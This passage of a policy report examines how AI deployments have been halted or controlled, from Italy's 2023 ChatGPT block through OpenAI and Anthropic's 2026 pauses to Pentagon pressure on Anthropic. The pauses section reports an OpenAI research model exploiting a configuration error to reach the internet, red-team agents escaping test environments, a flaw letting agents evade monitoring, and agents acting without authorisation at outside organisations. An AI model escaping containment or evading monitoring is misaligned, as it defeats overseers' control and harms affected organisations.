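Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did slightly better during the ban. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on faulty code from the chatbot, though they can't rule out that it had simply been a distraction.

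*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first draft of the 2024 paper, reported a far more alarming figure, a drop in output of about 50%. This was the fall in the chance of publishing a finished software release over two working days, among users who listed an employer or other organisation. The drop had disappeared by the middle of the week, and broader measures of output in the same draft showed no significant change. The 2024 version replaces the draft and uses a much larger sample.

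*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes. Programmers also picked up fewer new programming languages. In this study, beginners gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. The longer period makes the overall loss more believable than four days of data would, but the disagreement about beginners remains unresolved.

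Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore compared the stock-market values of Italian firms across industries during the block and concluded that it had hurt firms' productivity, according to Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023). Share prices reflect the losses investors expected from a ban, which may differ from the actual losses.

### How many Italians got round the block?

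The simplest way to reach ChatGPT from Italy during the block was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. The index of actual searches was 52 percentage points above this estimate on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. The index measures search interest relative to its own peak, not as a share of all searches.

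A search shows only that someone was curious, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted users of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The number using "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for a website to block, rose by roughly a tenth, while the number using Tor's publicly listed entry points hardly changed. That pattern fits people trying to get past a filter, but Tor has few users compared with ChatGPT, and the data don't include what users did once connected.

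Nobody measured how many Italians stopped using ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues found a month-long loss of productivity, which they probably would not have found if everyone had easily evaded the block, so some people must have gone without ChatGPT or switched to something worse. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, which suggests that the block restricted people more at work than at home. The block did not cover GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, so programmers kept access to it.

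In spring 2023, ChatGPT was a new chatbot that answered questions, and a programmer who lost access could go back to working as they had the year before. A company that has handed its customer service to an agent would lose much more under a ban. It would also find the ban harder to evade, because using an agent connected to company systems creates contracts, invoices and access records that an auditor can find.

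### DeepSeek and OpenClaw

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a chatbot that became popular worldwide in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company how it handled personal data, and by 29 January the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Because DeepSeek denied operating in Italy, the threat of losing that market gave the authority little leverage. OpenAI, by contrast, had wanted European customers and had negotiated its return.

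DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea. In February 2025 the country's privacy regulator persuaded the company to suspend new downloads while it corrected its handling of personal data, and the app returned to the stores in April. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek only from government devices. None of these measures affected copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models that other companies were already running on their own servers.

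China faced the reverse problem in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent written by an Austrian programmer, Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and can clear an inbox, book a restaurant or check its owner in for a flight. These tasks require broad access to private data and a connection to the outside world, so an attacker who tricked the agent could do real damage. People familiar with the matter told The Straits Times that government bodies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office computers (*China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*).

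The notices differed in severity. Some barred employees from installing OpenClaw at work or on personal phones that used the office network, and one person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Others only required prior approval. Several organisations told staff to report any copies already installed so that security teams could check and possibly remove them.

For everyone else, officials relied on advice. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes guidance from the industry ministry's vulnerability database to give OpenClaw as few permissions as possible and not to run it from an administrator account. While China restricted OpenClaw in government offices, a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications, and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu launched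 compatible tools.

There seem to be no published figures on how many state employees complied. The instruction to report existing copies implies that the agent had spread through state offices before the notices arrived. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually react very quickly to new technology, but that adoption of agents was "still outpacing them". This kind of ban should be easier to enforce than Italy's, because an employer can inspect its computers and dismiss people who disobey.

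### Products that reached Europe late

European regulators have rarely had to order AI products off the market, because companies have often held them back until they were confident about the law.

| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | The Irish privacy regulator said it had not received Google's risk assessment |
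| Meta's assistant Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | The Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Apple said EU competition rules could force it to weaken privacy and security |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that interpret images | September 2024 | Licence excludes companies and individuals based in the EU | Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation |

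These delays all concerned privacy or competition law, under which the EU could already impose large fines, rather than the AI Act's rules on dangerous models. Companies lost some European business but kept developing their products, since they could sell them elsewhere in the meantime. Meta also changed Meta AI during its delay, releasing it in Europe with fewer features than in the United States and without having trained it on Europeans' posts.

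Agents have followed a similar pattern. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for its user, to American subscribers in January 2025. A month later it extended access to several other countries, including the United Kingdom, but not to the EU. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025 but did not reach the EU until later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that Europe would take a while, but the company did not name a particular law as the obstacle.

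Companies have been much less willing to leave Europe than to postpone launches there. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, yet it kept its assistant available there. Postponing a launch gives a company time to see how regulators will act. A threat to leave is less believable because the company would lose hundreds of millions of potential customers to rivals.

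### Robotaxis and the suspension of Cruise

Robotaxis are an example of agents that need permission before they can operate, although they choose from far fewer actions than software agents do. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without drivers and a separate permit from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. In August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

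On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had at first not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, which Cruise disputed.

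Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in California as soon as the state ordered it to. Two days later it did the same in every other state, although none of them had required it. It recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it. By then General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

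Losing its permit contributed far more to this outcome than Cruise's fines, which played almost no part. Without the permit, Cruise could not earn money or gather driverless experience in its most important city, while Waymo continued to do both. Cruise paid $112,500 to the state commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. These payments total about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of what General Motors had invested in Cruise.

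Waymo kept its permits and expanded. At the end of 2025 it was still the only company that California allowed to charge the public for rides with no human driver, while Tesla's service in the San Francisco area used people behind the wheel. Texas once let companies run driverless cars without special state approval, but a 2025 law requires commercial operators to get authorisation from its motor vehicle department. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to impose a lighter penalty by issuing a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

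Permits work well for robotaxis partly because a car is easy to see. It carries a number plate, it runs on public roads, and bystanders film its mistakes. Officials can also restrict robotaxis in steps, as California did in August 2023 when it had Cruise halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. But a software agent can move to servers in another country within minutes, and its mistakes may appear only in a log that the developer controls. Regulators would therefore need access to those logs before they could apply California's methods to agents.

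### Pauses that no government ordered

In the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

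OpenAI stopped again in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI paused both training frontier models and using them inside the company. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses, and training restarted on 1 October with internet access barred.

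During these pauses, OpenAI's researchers lost time while rivals kept working, and the company still had to pay for computing. But the pauses were short and affected research rather than sales. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

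On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up sales of an upgrade without being ordered to, but it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and customers would have had their own reasons to avoid an agent that exceeded its instructions. Shelving the model served both safety and OpenAI's commercial interest, so the decision is not evidence of how OpenAI would handle a dangerous model that customers loved.

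Anthropic's change of policy is better evidence of pressure from competitors. In 2023 the company pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is what the race models predict. One can also defend the change as honest, since a promise doesn't protect anyone if the company expects to break it. Either way, Anthropic dropped the commitment when keeping it might have put the company at a disadvantage, though it still paused some of its work six months later because of a specific incident.

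Unlike these voluntary pauses, a law could bind competitors as well, which would remove Anthropic's reason for the change. It could also let someone other than the company check the repairs and set the conditions for restarting. But a developer that feared a long compulsory shutdown might disclose less than OpenAI did about its September incident. Voluntary pauses can also begin sooner, because the company knows about an incident before any official does. A law that required quick reporting and a short pause, lifted once outsiders had confirmed the repair, would preserve some of that speed.

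### Lobbying and campaign spending

Companies can also try to change the law before a restriction exists. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Nvidia declared $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a total of $5.79 million. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the different accounting methods that companies may use in their filings.

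Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying, but the newer ones are catching up. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Even so, Anthropic spent only about as much in its record quarter as it earns in 14 minutes at its October run rate.

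AI companies do not spend all of their lobbying money opposing regulation. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) lists export controls, children's safety online and the electricity costs of data centres among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on. OpenAI lobbied on security assessments for frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Antitrust protection matters for pauses because competitors who agree to slow down together may be accused of running a cartel. The lobbying filings record what a company discussed and how much it spent, but not which side it took.

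Election spending shows more about which side donors take, because the money goes to two rival networks. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First favors stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

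Groups that want stronger safeguards spent $39 million, slightly more than Leading the Future's total of about $34 million, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which relays CNBC's count of filings up to 20 October. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action complained in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation. That is not true of campaign spending, although because Anthropic is involved, much of the money on both sides came from people who profit from AI.

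Both networks concentrated on Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in the June Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge gives a somewhat lower total for the race, $21.3 million. Bores lost 39% to 35% to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for opponents of regulation.

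The industry was more cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance observers told him that the companies had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

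Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, according to a Fortune count reported by Stan, but Republicans lost many seats that year for reasons unrelated to AI. Public First did better with Democrats. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, and he was ahead in the first results, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

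AI networks spent a total of $79 million on congressional races, but the results give little reason to think that they bought control of the issue. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money may still influence politicians who want to avoid an $8 million attack, and election results would not show that effect. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million and intends to spend again in 2028.

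In Brussels, the law did move in the industry's direction. Technology companies spend €73 million a year lobbying EU institutions, more than any other sector, according to a report by two campaign groups covered in The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (2026). The Financial Times counted 302 meetings between Google and senior EU officials or members of parliament since June 2024, according to Dagens PS's *Google fick 302 möten i Bryssel*. Google devoted 22 of them to the "digital omnibus", a package that loosens AI rules and gives companies more freedom to train models on personal data. The campaign groups found that the proposal closely resembled the companies' demands.

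Similar wording does not prove that lobbying caused the change. Malte Lohan, who heads the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, argues that Europe needs simpler rules for its own sake, and many European politicians agree. The number of meetings is also a poor measure of influence. The environmental groups WWF and Transport & Environment had more meetings than Google but largely failed to stop the EU from weakening parts of its environmental programme. They mostly met Green and left-wing members, who are a minority, while the American companies met members from across the parliament.

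### Moving from sales to internal use

A company banned from selling an agent would still have the model, the engineers and the contracts for computing power. It could use the agent internally to speed up its own research, or to write software that it could sell instead. A ban limited to external deployment would then reduce the number of people using the agent but leave the developer with most of the abilities that worried the government.

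No government has banned sales of a frontier agent for long enough to test whether its developer would use it more internally. The available evidence comes from companies that already use their own models heavily. Anthropic says Claude already writes most of its code, so the company could use extra computing power immediately. The June 2026 order did not forbid Anthropic's American staff from using the two models, but it ended too soon for anyone to learn whether the company used them more while customers could not.

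A company's finances limit how far it could shift from selling its models to using them internally. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue, and it could not pay for its computing for long without selling something. If only one model were banned, the company could use it internally and pay its bills by selling older ones. A ban on every agent would make relying on internal use much harder to survive, unless investors believed that internal research would soon produce something the company could sell legally.

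A company's internal use of AI agents also affects people outside the company. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after a review that it began following the Hugging Face breach. Refusing to buy the product would not have protected those organisations. In September, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models internally for 11 days, which suggests that a rule covering internal use is at least workable.

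### Rules, reputation, liability and readiness

In most of these cases, the rule was only one of several reasons the company had to stop. Cruise, for example, pulled its cars from San Francisco because California suspended it, but it also pulled them from Texas and Arizona, where they remained legal. The company said it wanted to rebuild public trust. A badly injured pedestrian also had a claim against it, and it needed to fix a software fault before its cars could drive anywhere. Without the suspension, it might have stopped a little later for those reasons, or carried on.

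Launch delays are easier to analyse when a company offers the same product under different rules. EU competition law imposes special duties on Apple's iPhone software, which it classes as a "gatekeeper" service, but not on its Mac software. In the autumn of 2024 Apple let Europeans use Apple Intelligence on their Macs, at first in American English, but kept it off their iPhones until the following spring. A shortage of engineers or translators would have delayed both, so the rule is the most likely cause. However, Apple was in a dispute with the European Commission at the time and stood to gain from letting customers see what they were missing because of regulation.

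Google launched Bard in the United Kingdom in March 2023 but not in the EU until July. British privacy law was then almost identical to the EU's, but the regulators were different. Companies seem to respond to how they expect officials to behave at least as much as to the text of the law, so a government that passed a strict law and never enforced it should not expect the same delays.

The pauses of 2026 offer no comparison of this kind. When OpenAI stopped training in September, it was under investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency. The commission sent both OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information about safety incidents. OpenAI could also expect claims from organisations whose systems its agents had entered. Congress was considering shutdown powers, and a further breach would have strengthened the case for them. OpenAI's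 security staff had also just learned that their defences did not work. Any of these could have been reason enough to stop, and OpenAI had no need to record which one was decisive.

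## How a state could take exclusive control

Governments can also take over the decision to deploy, either by directing the companies that own frontier models or by owning the models themselves. They can do this in many ways without seizing a company. A government that chooses every customer for a model has a monopoly in practice, even if the developer still owns the weights.

| Form of control | What the government gets | Effect on private deployment |
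|---|---|---|
| Early access | Its agencies test or use a model before the public | A delay of weeks; the company still decides |
| A say over customers | Officials choose or approve the users | Sales continue, but only to approved users |
| Binding contracts | Use of a model on negotiated terms | Little, unless the contract demands exclusivity |
| Ownership stakes or vetoes | Profits and votes, or a veto on certain decisions | Little from a small stake; a veto can block a release |
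| Compelled production | Priority over other customers, or work the company would refuse | Other customers wait or lose computing capacity |
| Secrecy orders | Control over what a developer may disclose | No publication of methods or weights; hosted services may continue |
| Full nationalisation | The weights, the computers and the right to use them | Ends, unless the state sells or licenses access |
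| Joint project of several states | A shared system under a treaty | Ends in every member country if the treaty bans rivals |

During 2026 American officials used, proposed or threatened everything in the upper part of the table, down to compelled production.

### Early access and the choice of customers

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that leading AI companies saw cooperation with the White House as a way to avoid harsher measures. Early access alone requires little more than time from a developer, which can still release the model if officials object.

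Choosing a model's customers is a much larger power. The executive order of June 2026 asks companies to work with the administration to "select trusted partners" who receive a model before everyone else, according to Scientific American. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun dictating which companies and agencies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

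Until then Anthropic had picked the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing its Mythos cybersecurity model, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. CNBC's sources said companies would now need explicit government approval for their partners. Approvals would come through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched that week. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

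Both accounts could be partly true. The June order gives officials a role in choosing partners, and no published rule requires a company to accept their choice. But Anthropic had just lost two models for 18 days, so a company might well treat a request as an instruction. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* concludes that the government has acquired "de facto distribution authority", but it relies on CNBC's reporting and adds no sources. Neither account names a customer the White House turned away, which would be the clearest evidence of a veto.

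If officials have a veto, it slows deployment without ending it. A developer would sell first to the banks, utilities and agencies that officials trust, and to everyone else later. The government could limit sales to those first customers permanently by approving nobody else, without having to buy or seize anything.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also seek control as a customer. Anthropic was the first company to put its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon originally agreed to a $200 million contract that ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts adopt the phrase "any lawful use" within 180 days. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says this order directly conflicted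 with Anthropic's restrictions.

Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5:01pm that Friday to agree. If Anthropic did not, the Pentagon could cancel the contract, declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to cooperate. Copp and Duncan's *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff* quotes an official who said the Pentagon would use the company "regardless of if they want to or not". Another official, explaining the urgency, told Axios that "we need them and we need them now", according to Mint's *Hegseth sets Friday deadline for Anthropic to drop AI safeguards*.

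Anthropic refused, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Lawfare reports that the administration then dropped its threat to compel the company and did nearly the opposite. Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026), and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March.

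The contract was worth less than one day of Anthropic's sales at its October run rate, so losing it was a weak threat to a company that size. The designation could do more damage because it also affects Anthropic's sales to military contractors. As a plaintiff, Anthropic said it has lost billions of dollars in business. Its ordinary commercial products stayed on sale throughout.

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national-security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked the designation under that law, finding that the administration had punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to Reuters'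 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law 2–1 on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not reject Lin's reading of the narrower law. The majority differed from Lin on motive, concluding that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. It also found that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but that the error was harmless.

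Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning would apply to almost any developer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that agencies might now use the law against other American suppliers whose usage limits conflict with the government's wishes.

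Seventeen former national-security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They pointed to the four days between Hegseth's announcement and his formal determination as a sign that he found his reasons after deciding. They also warned, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. A government may reasonably refuse to buy a product that does not meet its needs. Whether it may also stop its contractors from using that product is a harder question, and it matters more for deployment because contractors employ far more people than the Pentagon's AI offices do.

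The case is still open. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court rules, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products from defence work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

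On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Emil Michael of the Pentagon said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he complained that Anthropic's terms prevented the Pentagon from using Claude to manage battles or develop weapons. He described broader restrictions than the two Anthropic says it insisted on. The shares were already falling that morning, so the timing does not show that he caused the fall, but a listed company is more exposed to such remarks than a private one.

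OpenAI has kept the Pentagon as a customer while claiming similar limits. It said in July that its defence contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those clauses are as firm as OpenAI suggests, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for terms it accepted from a competitor. Alternatively, the clauses may leave officials more room to decide what counts as surveillance or as directing a weapon. Only the full contracts could show which explanation is right.

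### Shares and vetoes

The federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest investment is a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. The government also holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto decisions such as closing plants or moving production abroad.

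On 5 June Trump said the government might also take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to take the idea further, while Anthropic stayed out of it. In July Sam Altman reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI, which would be worth $62.5 billion at the company's current valuation. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) adds that he wanted other developers to contribute a similar share.

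An ordinary 5% stake would give the government a financial interest in more deployment, since the shares gain value when the company sells more, but it would not let officials block a release. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares this to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. A golden share can give its holder a veto without any claim on profits. A government that wanted to restrain deployment would therefore do better to ask for a veto over releases than for a large block of shares.

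Stakes can also give a future government leverage. Doug Farrar, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, said stakes in the AI supply chain could help a later president "who wants to seriously regulate this industry". Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes him as a warning, although someone who favours restriction would welcome this. Officials can also have influence without shares. The government owned none of Nvidia when the company's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, less than two weeks after removing him, allegedly under heavy lobbying from the White House.

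### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president direct private industry to meet defence needs. Rozenshtein argues that its two main kinds of power over production have very different legal standing. The government routinely uses the Act to put its orders ahead of a company's other orders. It can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but have barely used it since.

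In February the Pentagon could have demanded the existing Claude without the contractual limits. The government would have argued that this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic that the limits were part of the product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government, though neither argument is certain to win.

The other possible demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safeguards. That looks much more like ordering a new product, and the regulations normally let companies reject orders for things they do not supply. Retraining might also force a company to express values it rejects, which could violate the First Amendment. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms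 of service (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026).

Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under the Act faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large developer, so the prison term is the main deterrent. Rozenshtein expects that a company would obey under protest and go straight to court. He also notes that the threat of an order can be enough, because a company that cannot predict how a court would rule may prefer to negotiate, though the threat did not work on Anthropic in February. The Act was due to lapse at the end of September 2026, so any later order would depend on Congress having extended it.

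Compelled production is a poor tool for keeping AI out of use, because it is meant to increase supply. But a president could indirectly reduce private deployment by allocating chips or data centres to the military, which would leave less computing power for commercial customers. The Act allows such control over the civilian market only when a material is scarce and essential to defence, and the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. A shortage of advanced chips might meet those conditions.

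### Secrecy orders and seizure

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must order an invention kept secret when a defence agency finds that publishing it would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. Roughly 6,000 were in force in the mid-2020s. An inventor who violates an order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years, while an inventor who obeys can claim compensation.

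The Act reaches only inventions in patent applications, and AI companies protect their weights and training methods mainly by keeping them secret. A developer could avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. The government's ordinary classification rules also cover only information that it owns, produces or controls. Nuclear-weapons data is secret from the moment someone creates it, but no American law treats AI research that way. To keep a training method secret, the government would have to pay for the research, obtain control by contract, or persuade Congress to pass a new law. Even then, a company could often keep selling answers from a hosted model without revealing how it worked.

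The Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* limits a president's power to seize a company. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court ruled six to three that he could not do so without authority from Congress, which had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. In a separate opinion that became the standard test, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will.

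A president who seized an AI developer by executive order would probably lose under that test, unless a court found a statute that allowed it. One candidate is a 1948 law that lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. But that law covers "articles or materials", and a hosted AI model may be neither. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a new law, but the government would still have to pay, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for private property taken for public use. The Supreme Court ruled in a 1984 case about the chemical company Monsanto that trade secrets can count as property.

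Buying Anthropic and OpenAI at their present valuations would cost about $2.75 trillion, around 275 times the roughly $10 billion the government had committed to its other stakes by February 2026. Including Google, Meta and xAI would raise the cost further. The government would also get less than it paid for if the staff left, since it can seize weights and data centres but cannot force researchers to work for it.

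Restricting a product is much cheaper for a government than nationalising it. Courts do not usually treat a rule that forbids a dangerous use of property as a taking, so a government can often ban a product without compensating its owner. A state that wanted only to stop the deployment of agentic AI would therefore have little reason to nationalise the systems unless it also wanted to use them itself.

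### China's hold over its developers

The Chinese government already has many of the powers that American officials would have to seek from Congress. Public chatbots need its approval, and it holds small stakes with special rights in major technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. The Communist Party has organisations inside large private firms. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to help with intelligence work. Since 2020, export rules have let officials block the transfer abroad of algorithms such as TikTok's.

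Chinese companies also know what can happen if they defy officials. In November 2020, shortly after Jack Ma, the founder of the financial company Ant Group, criticised regulators in public, they stopped the company from selling about $37 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin. A Chinese developer in Anthropic's position could not expect a judge to block a government order, so a private warning is probably enough to make most developers comply.

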